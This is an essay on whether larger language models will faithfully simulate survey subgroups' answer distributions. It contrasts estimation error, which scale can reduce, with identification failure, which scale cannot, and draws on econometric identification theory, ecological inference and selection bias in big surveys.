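# Will scale fix language-model simulation of subgroups? Estimation error and identification failure

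## Simulating a subgroup's answers with a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Social scientists, pollsters and AI developers use these models to estimate how people would answer survey questions. They write a prompt that describes a person or a group, add the question, and compare the probability the model assigns to each answer with how real respondents answered. The models often get the group's answers wrong, and researchers disagree about whether larger models with more training text will fix this.

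A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more stated attributes, such as rural women over 60. Its response distribution is the share of the subgroup that would choose each answer to a question. Fidelity is how closely a model's simulated response distribution matches the one measured by surveying people in the subgroup.

### One prompt, one group

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) built their prompts from the World Values Survey, an interview survey carried out in many countries. One prompt starts with a region, Bangladesh, followed by six questions with their answers. The answers describe a millennial woman with a primary education who counts herself as working class, regards religion as very important and lives in a rural area. The prompt ends with a seventh question, about how important family is in her life, which the model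 has to answer by continuing the text. The options are very, rather, not very and not at all important.

The model's target is a group's distribution of answers, although the prompt reads like an interview with one woman. Ziems and colleagues pool the survey respondents who match the whole description and calculate the share who chose each option. If 80% of these women chose "very important", a faithful model gives that option a probability of 0.8. A model that gives it a probability of 1 predicts the typical woman's answer but misrepresents the group, because it leaves out the 20% who answered differently.

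The human data in the comparison also has errors. Ziems and colleagues keep a question only if at least 30 people from the group answered it, and with 30 people the estimate of a true 80% share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that merges 20 datasets of human answers, sets the minimum at 300 for the large surveys, which cuts that error to about 2 points. In exchange, its prompts describe groups in less detail, with one attribute at a time, such as "rural" or "female", because groups that combine several attributes soon become too small to measure well.

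### Where the practice came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the practice its usual name, silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many*. They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each respondent's traits, such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance, into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for". Its average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among respondents. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Simulated and reported votes also correlated closely across individuals, at 0.90 to 0.94 in the three years. Among independents, however, the correlation was at most 0.41, and it was 0.02 in 2020.

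The statistical idea behind this is simple, and much of the later dispute turns on it. Write B for a backstory and V for a vote. The overall share of each vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

summed over all backstories. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country, so the mix of backstories implicit in a model, its P(B), is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replace that mix with the backstories of a representative survey. The replacement repairs P(B) and nothing else. P(V | B), the answer given the description, still comes from the model, and they state openly that the method works only as long as the model gets this part right. For the Bangladeshi women, P(V | B) is the whole problem.

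Simulation is most tempting where there are few people to ask, as in training AI systems on human values. Developers train these systems on people's ratings, such as which of two replies is better or whether a reply is harmful. A large pool of raters may include only a handful from any one group. SimBench includes DICES, a dataset of people's safety judgements on chatbot conversations, for which Hu and colleagues accept groups as small as ten. With ten raters, the standard error on a share of 80% is about 13 points. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which compares simulation methods across groups of different sizes, also treats small groups as the harder case.

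Simulated answers could fill such a gap if they were faithful. If not, they would train the system on a wrong account of what the group values, with few members of the group on hand to notice. Beyond the question of accuracy, Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulated answers can deprive marginalised communities of their chance to shape decisions that affect them.

### Two kinds of model

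A base model, such as the GPT-3 of 2022, has only been pre-trained. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text, the corpus. Given the Bangladeshi interview, a base model continues the document.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which responses they prefer. Everyday chatbots are instruction-tuned. Given the same interview, such a model replies as an assistant would to a request. Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, reasoning that further training tends to narrow the spread of a model's answers. Researchers cannot do the same with frontier models because, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) points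 out, developers do not release the base versions.

### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

The most direct method is to read off token probabilities. The prompt ends where the answer should begin, and the researcher looks up the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, then rescales them to sum to one. This suits base models well. Hu and colleagues found that even a base model with only half a billion parameters put as much as 98% of its probability on the answer letters. A known weakness is that the order of the options can sway the probabilities. Ziems and colleagues score the full text of each option together with its letter. The method is unavailable for some models. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) could not get usable token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched on.

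Repeated sampling needs only the model's output. The researcher runs the prompt many times and counts the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes running each question 500 times at a temperature of 0.9 (temperature controls how varied the model's choices are) and treating any reply that matches no option as a non-response. If the reply is a single letter and the temperature is 1, the counts converge on the token probabilities. The two methods differ when the model writes a longer reply. Grief-Albert and colleagues let the model answer in free text without seeing the options, then use a second model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. This removes the effect of option order but adds the second model's sorting errors. Researchers can also reduce the number of runs by asking for many answers in one reply, such as a string of 30 letters that each stand for one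 member of the group.

The third method is to ask the model for the percentages. Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is a group of people who share certain characteristics, and instruct it to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers that add up to 100. The reply itself gives the distribution, so no sampling is needed to estimate it.

The method used to get a distribution of answers from a language model affects how accurate that distribution is. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told the model how often the coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The same model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. Since the right answer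 was in the prompt, ignorance cannot explain the gap.

Survey questions gave similar results. Meister and colleagues measured error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, on which a uniform guess, with equal shares for every option, scored 0.363. GPT-4, an instruction-tuned model, scored 0.550 when they used its token probabilities, 0.278 when it generated strings of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. It therefore did much worse than a uniform guess by the first method and clearly better by the other two. Elicitation error is error that arises because a model's answers do not express what it has learned, and a single score cannot separate it from a real lack of information.

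Following this evidence, Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models and ask instruction-tuned models for percentages. This measures each kind of model with the method most likely to work well for it, but comparing the two kinds then changes both the model and the method.

### Measuring the distance

The literature mostly uses three measures of error. In the invented figures below, the first row gives the Bangladeshi women's true shares, and the other rows give the shares from three models.

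| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Total variation | KL divergence | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | infinite | 0.05 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the survey's shares pᵢ and the model's shares qᵢ:

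TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

For model A this is ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20, which means that the model puts one fifth of its probability on the wrong option. The measure runs from 0 to 1. Meister and colleagues average it over groups and questions to get the error figures above. Hu and colleagues convert it to a score on which 100 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than a uniform guess, and negative values are worse than that guess.

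KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) works with ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

For model A, the first option contributes 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.23, the second contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.30) = −0.11, and the other two contribute nothing, for a total of 0.12. Zero means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit. Model C is the best of the three by total variation, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives no probability to an answer that 5% of the women chose. Hu and colleagues prefer total variation partly for this reason. Ziems and colleagues use KL divergence, which suits a study of scale because it is closely related to the loss that pre-training reduces.

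Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. Models A and B have the same total variation distance, although A moved a fifth of the women from "very" to "rather important" and B moved them all the way to "not at all". Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, counts how far the probability has to travel. In the form that da Silva and colleagues use, for K ordered options,

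EMD(p, q) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|,

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the running totals of the shares up to option k, and the sum stops at K − 1. Model A's running totals differ from the survey's only at the first option, by 0.20, so its distance is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. Model B's differ by 0.20 at each of the first three, which gives 0.60/3 = 0.20.

A simulator can have a low average on any of these measures and still do poorly for a particular group. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) studies survey simulators that learn from small pilot samples. Its best simulator had an earth mover's distance of 0.17 over all 1,392 respondents, but 0.27 for the 215 conservatives among them.

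### The argument from scale

The case for expecting larger models to solve the problem has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Fidelity rises with scale, meaning more parameters, more training text and more computing power.
2. The trend will continue as developers build larger models.
3. The error that remains is of the kind that scale removes.
4. Therefore the error on subgroups will vanish.

The first premise is almost as old as the practice. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), which re-ran four human-subject studies on language models, reports more faithful simulations from larger models in the first three. Hu and colleagues, using 45 models, conclude that simulation ability "is a capability that improves with scale", though they expect diminishing returns from scale alone. Ziems and colleagues go furthest, writing that scale alone could substantially reduce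 the KL divergence on the World Values Survey questions, "approaching zero within a reasonable horizon". They advise caution about such extrapolations and expect slower progress for populations that English web text covers thinly. Neither Hu's team nor Ziems's asserts the conclusion for every subgroup, so the numbered argument is a stronger version of a view that each holds in part.

The opposing view is that the training text does not contain the necessary information. Its proponents can accept the first premise, and the second for some time to come, since a larger model may well extract more from the corpus. They dispute the third. They argue that rural Bangladeshi women with a primary education write very little of the training text, and that people who do write seldom state their age, schooling and religion alongside their opinions. The corpus could therefore be the same whether 80% or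 60% of these women call family very important. A larger model would reproduce that corpus more accurately without estimating the women's answers any better.

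## Estimation error and identification failure defined

Economists worked out the idea behind this objection in the 1940s, when they wanted to know what they could learn from market data about how buyers and sellers behave. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split the task into two steps. The economist first uses the observations to infer the probability distribution that produced them, then uses that distribution to infer the quantities that describe behaviour. A bigger sample helps with the first step but not the second, which is the identification problem.

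Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the general definition of identification. They imagine a researcher who knows the distribution of the observable data exactly, as if from an unlimited sample, and write that "anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference." Two possible worlds are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every world observationally equivalent to the true one.

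In symbols, let w be a possible world, P(w) the distribution of data it generates, and θ(w) the estimand, which is the quantity one wants to know. Here that is a subgroup's response distribution on some question. The estimand is identified if, for any two worlds w and w′ that the researcher considers possible,

P(w) = P(w′) implies θ(w) = θ(w′).

If this condition fails, the researcher is left with an identified set, which contains every value of the estimand compatible with the data and the assumptions.

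For a language model, the data are the corpus, treated as a sample from some process that produces text. Estimation error shrinks with more data of the same kind or with a model that fits the data better. Identification failure occurs when different values of the estimand would produce exactly the same data. Manski (2024) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that sampling problems diminish as observations accumulate, while an identification problem can be solved only by stronger assumptions or a new sampling process that produces different data.

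### A population that is 60% in favour

Suppose a corpus reveals that exactly 60% of a population favours some policy. It also reveals how large each subgroup is, but nothing about how any subgroup answers. Let s be a subgroup's share of the population, b the share in favour within it, and r the share in favour among everyone else. Then

0.60 = s·b + (1 − s)·r, so b = (0.60 − (1 − s)·r) / s.

The only thing the researcher knows about r is that it lies between 0 and 1.

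Suppose a subgroup makes up 80% of the population. If nobody outside it is in favour, the subgroup supplies all 60 percentage points of support, so b = 0.60/0.80 = 75%. If everybody outside it is in favour, they supply 20 of the 60 points and the subgroup supplies the other 40, so b = 0.40/0.80 = 50%. Every value in between is also possible, so the identified set runs from 50% to 75%.

Suppose instead that the subgroup makes up 20% of the population. If three quarters of the others are in favour, they contribute 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 points, which is the whole total, so b is 0%. If half of the others are in favour, they contribute 40 points, and everyone in the subgroup must be in favour to make up the remaining 20, so b is 100%. The identified set runs from 0% to 100%, so we can't learn anything about this subgroup from the total.

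For a total y, the general formula is

max(0, (y − (1 − s)) / s) ≤ b ≤ min(1, y / s).

*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for populations divided into neighbourhoods. If the overall rate is 60%, the rate within any subgroup that makes up 40% of the population or less could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The groups people most want to simulate are usually much smaller than that.

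More data on the total does not narrow either subgroup's range. A poll of 1,000 people estimates the 60% total with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a poll of a million cuts this to 0.05. The bigger poll locates the endpoints of the large subgroup's range more precisely, but they stay 25 points apart because the width is (1 − s)/s, which does not depend on sample size. The small subgroup's range stays the same, since any total between 20% and 80% gives that range.

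Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce a real case from Duncan and Davis (1953). Of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. From these totals alone, one can infer only that between 1.6% and 8.8% of the white women worked in domestic service, while the figure for nonwhite women could be anything from 0% to 100%. Cho and Manski also consider using vote totals from many precincts (polling districts) to learn how each of two racial groups voted. Each further precinct adds one equation and two unknowns, so adding precincts doesn't remove the indeterminacy.

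A different kind of data can narrow the identified set a great deal. Suppose half the population lives in the countryside, where 90% are in favour, and half in the city, where 30% are. Suppose also that the small subgroup lives entirely in the countryside and makes up 40% of the people there. Of every 100 country people, 90 are in favour, and at most 60 of those are outside the subgroup, so at least 30 of the 40 people in the subgroup must be in favour. The overall total is still 60% and the subgroup is still a fifth of the population, but its identified set has shrunk from 0–100% to 75–100%.

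### Data, assumptions and estimand

Whether a subgroup's opinion is identified therefore depends on both the data and the estimand. The total alone does not identify the large subgroup's exact share in favour, but it does show that the share is at least half. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, give an example in which the response distribution is identified but its explanation is not. A survey that asks each person once may find that 60% chose an answer. The survey cannot distinguish whether this reflects stable differences between people or whether each person would choose the answer 60% of the time.

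Assumptions are harder to keep track of, partly because identification always requires them. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) notes that it requires a model, by which economists mean a set of assumptions about how the data arise and how they were collected. Cho and Manski show how much these assumptions can matter with an example of two precincts. In the first, 30% of voters are black and 60% of all votes go to the Democrat. In the second, about 45% of voters are black and about 51% of votes go to the Democrat. If each racial group votes the same way in both precincts, the only solution is that 19% of black voters and 78% of white voters chose the Democrat. If support for the Democrat within each precinct instead doesn't vary by race, the Democrat won 60% of black voters in the first precinct and 51% in the second. Both assumptions fit the vote totals perfectly, so the totals can't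 be used to choose between them.

Weaker assumptions narrow the set without reducing it to a point. Elzayn and colleagues estimated Covid-19 vaccination rates among Republicans and Democrats from county totals. They assumed only that the difference between the parties within a county runs in the same direction as the difference within a party between counties of different political make-up. This narrowed the interval for the gap between the parties by about 67% and ruled out a gap of zero. The resulting ranges were 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. Their grounds for the assumption included about a million individual vaccination records, which showed both differences running the same way. Koopmans and Reiersol insist on such grounds, arguing that an assumption should come from prior knowledge of the subject and not from the wish to identify the quantity.

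A language model returns a single answer distribution with no interval, even when the corpus leaves a range of answers open. Every point in that range fits the text equally well, so the point the model returns must depend on how its design and training make it generalise where the text doesn't settle the answer. One model might treat the small subgroup like everyone else and return 60%, while another might extrapolate from similar groups and return 75%.

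Either model may be right. If the true share is 60%, the model that ignores the subgroup has no error, although the estimand is not identified. But if the true share were 20% and the text distribution were the same, the same training would still lead to 60%. A good score on one subgroup is therefore weak evidence that the corpus contained the answer, since the model's tendencies may just have happened to match that subgroup.

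The same thing happens when researchers construct artificial respondents. In one of Wu and Xiao's cases, given the share of people with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan, anywhere from 0% to 40.6% of people could have had both. A standard independence assumption put the figure at 21.2%, and the survey records showed 28.0%.

The width of the identified set also limits the accuracy any method can guarantee. If the set runs from 50% to 75%, a guess of 62.5% is off by at most 12.5 points. If it runs from 0% to 100%, the safest guess is 50%, which could be off by 50 points. Further training on the same kind of text cannot reduce either of these maximum errors.

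### Four parts of a model's error

The error that a researcher measures mixes identification failure with three other things. For a single answer option, write

- p̂ for the share in the survey used as a benchmark,
- p for the true share in the whole subgroup,
- t for the share this kind of model would settle on given unlimited capacity and unlimited text from the same process,
- m for the share implied by what the actual model has learned,
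- o for the share the researcher reads off from its output.

The measured error then splits exactly:

o − p̂ = (o − m) + (m − t) + (t − p) + (p − p̂).

From left to right, the terms are elicitation error, estimation error, the error due to identification failure, and sampling noise in the benchmark. If the corpus identifies the estimand and the training method is sound, t equals p and the third term is zero. The split is more useful for reasoning about the errors than for calculating them, because nobody observes m or t directly.

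Suppose the survey puts the Bangladeshi women's "very important" share at 80%, the true figure is 78%, t is 65%, m is 60% and the output is 70%. (All five numbers are invented.) The measured error is −10 points, made up of +10 from elicitation, −5 from estimation, −13 from identification and −2 from the survey. A better prompt that drew out exactly what the model had learned would lower the output to 60% and double the measured error. The parts can cancel, so removing one does not always improve the score. If the measure is total variation distance, the sum of the four distances is only an upper limit on the total.

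| Part of the error | More parameters | More of the same text | New kinds of data | Better prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark noise | No | No | Only more survey respondents | No |
| Estimation | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Identification | No | No | Yes | Only if the prompt adds information |
| Elicitation | Uncertain | Uncertain | Sometimes, through further training | Yes |

Noise in the human benchmark can be mistaken for model error. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares simulated and surveyed answers for groups described in increasing detail. As the detail increased, the total variation error of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 0.212 to 0.269. But narrower groups contain fewer respondents, so the human data also became noisier. After adjusting for that noise, the model's error hardly changed with the level of detail.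 One way to account for such noise is to measure how closely a second human sample matches the first, as *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) does. A simulation that matches the first sample equally well has no room to improve on that test.

More parameters and more text move m towards t. In the invented example, this brings the model 5 points closer to the truth, so error on the subgroup falls with scale even though the corpus does not identify the answer. The error stops falling at 13 points. With other numbers, t could be further from the truth than m is, and scale would then make the simulation worse.

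Prompting mainly affects elicitation error, as it did with the biased coin. A prompt that includes real answers from members of the subgroup may also reduce identification error, but that reduction comes from the new data the researcher has added.

### Facts stated once, or never

Suppose only one document on the web bears on a question, and it reports that 80% of a subgroup gave a certain answer. The evidence is thin, but this is an estimation problem. If the report would have given 60% had the true share been 60%, the two possible worlds produce different text, so the estimand is identified. Scale helps. If one document in a billion contains such a report, a corpus of a billion documents has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a corpus of ten billion is almost certain to. A larger model is also more likely to retain a fact that appears only once in its training data. This argument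 assumes that such reports are reasonably accurate. If invented figures circulate as freely as real ones, the text may be the same in both worlds, in which case the estimand is not identified.

A fact that no document states can also be identified. Suppose the corpus reports that 60% of the population is in favour, that a subgroup makes up 20% of it, and that 55% of everyone else is in favour. The subgroup's share in favour must then be (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.55)/0.20 = 80%. A model that gets this wrong has failed to work out or express something its training text implies.

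Koopmans and Reiersol give a subtler example. Two quantities lie on a straight line, and a researcher who can observe them only with normally distributed measurement error must infer its slope. If the underlying quantities are also normally distributed, infinitely many slopes produce the same distribution of measurements. If they follow any other distribution, the distribution of the measurements determines the slope. The researcher can in principle test from the data which case holds.

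This weakens one step in the sceptics' case. Text can contain information about how opinions vary with age, schooling and religion even though people seldom state these traits next to their opinions. The traits are latent variables, which shape the data but are not recorded in it. Latent variables can leave traces, which statisticians can sometimes use to recover hidden groups with mixture models, which treat the data as a blend of several unlabelled sources.

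### Weak identification

The distinction is hardest to apply when the data can separate two worlds, but only with enormous samples. Economists call this weak identification. In the subgroup example above, a one-point mistake about everyone else (56% instead of 55%) moves the estimate for the subgroup from 80% to 76%. The same mistake moves the estimate further when the subgroup is smaller.

Suppose that members of a subgroup write some of the documents on a topic without being marked as members, and that the researcher knows for certain that 55% of the other documents are favourable. In one world 80% of the subgroup's documents are favourable, and in another 60% are. If the subgroup writes a fifth of the documents, the overall favourable share differs between the worlds by 4 points, and about 600 documents are enough to make that difference twice the standard error. If it writes one document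 in 10,000, the difference is 0.002 points, and reaching the same ratio takes about 2.5 billion documents on that topic. By the definition, the favourable share of the subgroup's documents is identified for both subgroup sizes.

Manski therefore places weak identification under statistical inference, and by the definitions used here it counts as estimation error. That classification is logically correct, but weak identification is still a problem in practice. The case with 2.5 billion documents depends on the 55% being right to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. Without that assumption, identification fails outright. According to *Theory of Weak Identification in Semiparametric Models* (2019), many estimators of weakly identified quantities are also biased, and standard significance tests on them can have substantially wrong error rates.

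Learning can be slow even without such an extreme imbalance. *Convergence Rates of Latent Topic Models Under Relaxed Identifiability Conditions* (Wang, 2018) studies a simple model of text in which each document mixes several hidden topics. Even when unlimited text would narrow the topics down to finitely many possibilities, the worst-case error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of documents, rather than the usual square root. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10,000 times as many documents, rather than 100 times.

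On a scaling curve, such a case would be hard to tell from a true identification failure. Over any range of model sizes that developers can afford to test, both would look like a floor, meaning an error that remains however large the model becomes. In both cases, reporting a range is also more honest than reporting a single figure. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that produces such ranges for hidden quantities by keeping every value whose consequences agree well enough with the observed data. In separate tests under weak identification and true non-identifiability, the method's ranges contained the true value as often as they were designed to, while those from several standard methods could miss it much more often than their stated error rate.

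### Two meanings of "more data"

"More data" can mean more draws from the same process or data from a new source. In the 60% example, a larger poll on the total adds draws from the same process. The breakdown by city and countryside is a new source, and only it narrowed the range for the small subgroup.

The difference also applies to data that researchers collect from language models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers a researcher who uses models to label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, and wants to know the true share of toxic texts. The paper proves that without outside information about the models' errors, this share could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many times the researcher repeats the prompt and however many models they use. The same labels could appear even if they were unrelated to the truth. Agreement between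 models does not rule this out, because models trained on overlapping text can make the same mistakes.

A sample of texts with known labels can narrow the range of possible values for the true share of toxic texts. Suppose the models flag 60% of texts as toxic, and the sample shows that they flag at least 90% of the toxic texts and pass at least 90% of the harmless ones. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the true share then lies between 56% and 67%. The hand-labelled sample may be tiny compared with the number of prompts, but it provides information about the models' error rates that the prompts alone do not.

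People who argue from scale often switch between the two meanings. Their first premise, that fidelity rises with scale, rests on comparisons between existing models. Between model generations, developers often enlarge the corpus and also change its sources, by adding languages, transcripts or licensed archives, so an improvement on some subgroup could come from either change. An improvement that came from a new source is little evidence of what another tenfold increase in the old kind of text would do. The third premise, that the remaining error is of the kind scale removes, amounts to assuming that the existing kind of text identifies the subgroup's answers. Someone who defends it by pointing out that future corpora will include interviews with rural women has switched to an argument that relies on new data collection.

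Sceptics can make the opposite mistake when they say that more data will not help. For an unidentified estimand, this is true only if the new data come from the same process as the old, and what counts as the same process depends on how one describes it. If the process is English web text, interviews in Bengali are a new source. If it is everything that people anywhere put into writing, the same interviews are rare draws that a large enough corpus would eventually contain, and the problem becomes one of weak identification. Neither side can settle whether more data would help without saying which process they mean.

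## What a text corpus leaves out about a subgroup

Developers today draw mostly on public text, such as web pages, forums, books and news. The case that this text fails to identify a subgroup's answers has four premises. First, most text does not record who wrote it. Second, people who write differ from people who don't. Third, outsiders write much of the text about a group. Fourth, people publish things they would not tell an interviewer, and tell interviewers things they would not publish. Any one of these premises would be enough if it held without exception. None does, so the strength of the case depends on how large the exceptions are.

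### Most text does not record its author

Suppose people over 60 and people under 60 each write half of the posts about a policy, and no post gives its author's age. In one world, 80% of the older group's posts and 40% of the younger group's posts favour the policy. In another, the figures are reversed. In both worlds 60% of all posts favour the policy, and if the two groups write alike in every other respect, the two corpora are identical. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) treat this missing link between text and author as a basic limit of models trained on web text.

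The condition that the two groups write alike in every other respect does not hold. People mention grandchildren or school exams, post in forums for nurses or farmers, and write in styles that vary with age and background. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes language models' ability to infer such traits from text as well established. In *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) studied programs that match Reddit comments to their authors. When the true author was not among the candidates, the programs tended to pick someone from the same demographic group, which they could not have done if style were unrelated to demographic group.

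Detecting these traces takes a lot of text. Wyss and Overdorf needed at least 6,280 words of English from each author, and they note that this selected for people with strong English. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) predicts age, gender and party from speeches in the US Congress, with a target of 4,000 words per speaker. Most people who give an opinion online write far less than that in any one place.

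The opinions in a text also serve as clues to its author's subgroup, which can distort estimates of what each subgroup thinks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* gave six frontier models three texts by authors of known age, chosen to run against stereotype, and reports misjudged ages and poorly calibrated confidence. Three texts are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, but a hypothetical example shows why it would matter. Suppose 60 of 100 older writers and 40 of 100 younger writers oppose a policy. Suppose also that a model treats opposition as a sign of age, and so misclassifies 12 younger opponents as old and 12 older supporters as young. It would then find 72% opposition among the "old" and 28% among the "young", a gap of 44 points when the real gap is 20.

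To correct for this, the training data must include some text that reveals the writer's age, such as "as a 67-year-old farmer, I ...", although mixture models can sometimes work without it. Identification failure due to missing ages alone therefore seems avoidable for many groups. But people who mention their age when they give an opinion may think differently from people of the same age who don't mention it or who never post.

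### The people who write differ from the people who don't

Suppose every text carries a complete and honest description of its author. One in ten members of a subgroup writes about a policy, and 80% of these writers favour it. The subgroup's true level of support is 80% if the silent members favour the policy at the same rate, and 44% if only 40% of them do, but the text is the same in both cases. With no assumption about the silent members, the identified set for the subgroup's support runs from 8% to 98%.

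A small share of people write much of the text that is public. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* found that a small group of highly active users, most of them Democrats, write the bulk of tweets by US adults. VentureBeat's *Pew finds 69% of Twitter's most prolific users are Democrats* (2020) reports that 10% of users produced 92% of the tweets, and that 69% of the highly active users were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

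Researchers can adjust for party, but a field experiment suggests that other differences are harder to adjust for. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Only 331 of them wrote anything. No demographic trait significantly predicted silence, but the silent members were more likely to find the discussions toxic and the group polarised. Among those who wrote, people who felt furthest from the group's views wrote more. Reweighting the comments by age and sex would not correct for either of these differences.

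Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the damage. Let G be 1 for a person who is in favour and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 if that person's opinion is in the data and 0 if not. Write f for the share of people included, ρ for the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and σ for the standard deviation of G. Then

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

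To derive the formula, we write the average of G among the people included as the average of R·G over everyone, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), since √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable like R. Dividing by f gives the formula, which holds for any data set, provided the recorded opinions are accurate.

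Suppose a population is evenly split, so that σ is 0.5, the data cover 1% of it, and ρ is −0.005. The error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, so data on 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as that sample. Meng estimated a correlation of roughly this size for people who reported a Trump vote to a large survey in 2016. A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of this size, such as 0.95% among supporters and 1.05% among everyone else.

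The usual formula for a random sample gives the estimate from the 2.3 million records a standard error of 0.03 points, so a researcher who trusted it would be very confident in a figure about 76 standard errors from the truth. The researcher could not detect the error from the records, because everyone in them has R = 1 and they contain no direct information about ρ. A population that is 47.5% in favour, with no selection, yields the same records as one that is 50% in favour with the slight selection just described.

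Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. If twice as many people answer in the same proportions (1.9% of supporters and 2.1% of the rest), the share in the data is still 47.5%, because the correlation grows just enough to cancel the increase in f. More posts from people already in the data don't change f, which depends on the number of people, not the number of words.

A language model can learn that a post comes from a particular kind of person and condition on that, rather than taking a plain average of its corpus. But the formula also applies within each subgroup, with f and ρ calculated among its members. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) makes the same comparison with survey practice, likening views missing from training text to people missing from a pollster's sampling list.

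In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) applied Meng's formula to three online surveys of Covid-19 vaccination. They compared the surveys with the true answer, which was the government's count of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
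| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The surveys' weighting matters more here than their sample sizes. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were almost 20 points short of their share of the population, which explains part of its error. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and in late May its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high. Either vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same education and race, or some respondents misreported.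 Silicon sampling corrects for composition in the same way, by weighting each backstory, so it has the same weakness.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, defend it in their reply, *Big data, big problems*. They accept that it overestimated vaccination but point out that they built it to follow trends and compare places. By early May its ranking of the US states had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the official one, and by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank them as well. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the survey was also better at comparing groups than at estimating the overall rate. Its estimate of the overall US vaccination rate was as accurate as one from a random sample of 7 people. Its estimate of the difference between women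 and men was as accurate as one from a random sample of 1,999, since subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes any bias that affects both equally.

I think this is the best objection to the second premise, and it also applies to text. A corpus could be badly wrong about the level of support in two groups and still be informative about the difference between them, provided selection works in much the same way in both. That was only roughly true even here, since the women's lead was 5 points in the survey but actually 7. Yang and colleagues could check because official records existed for each sex, but there are no such records for most subgroups and most opinions.

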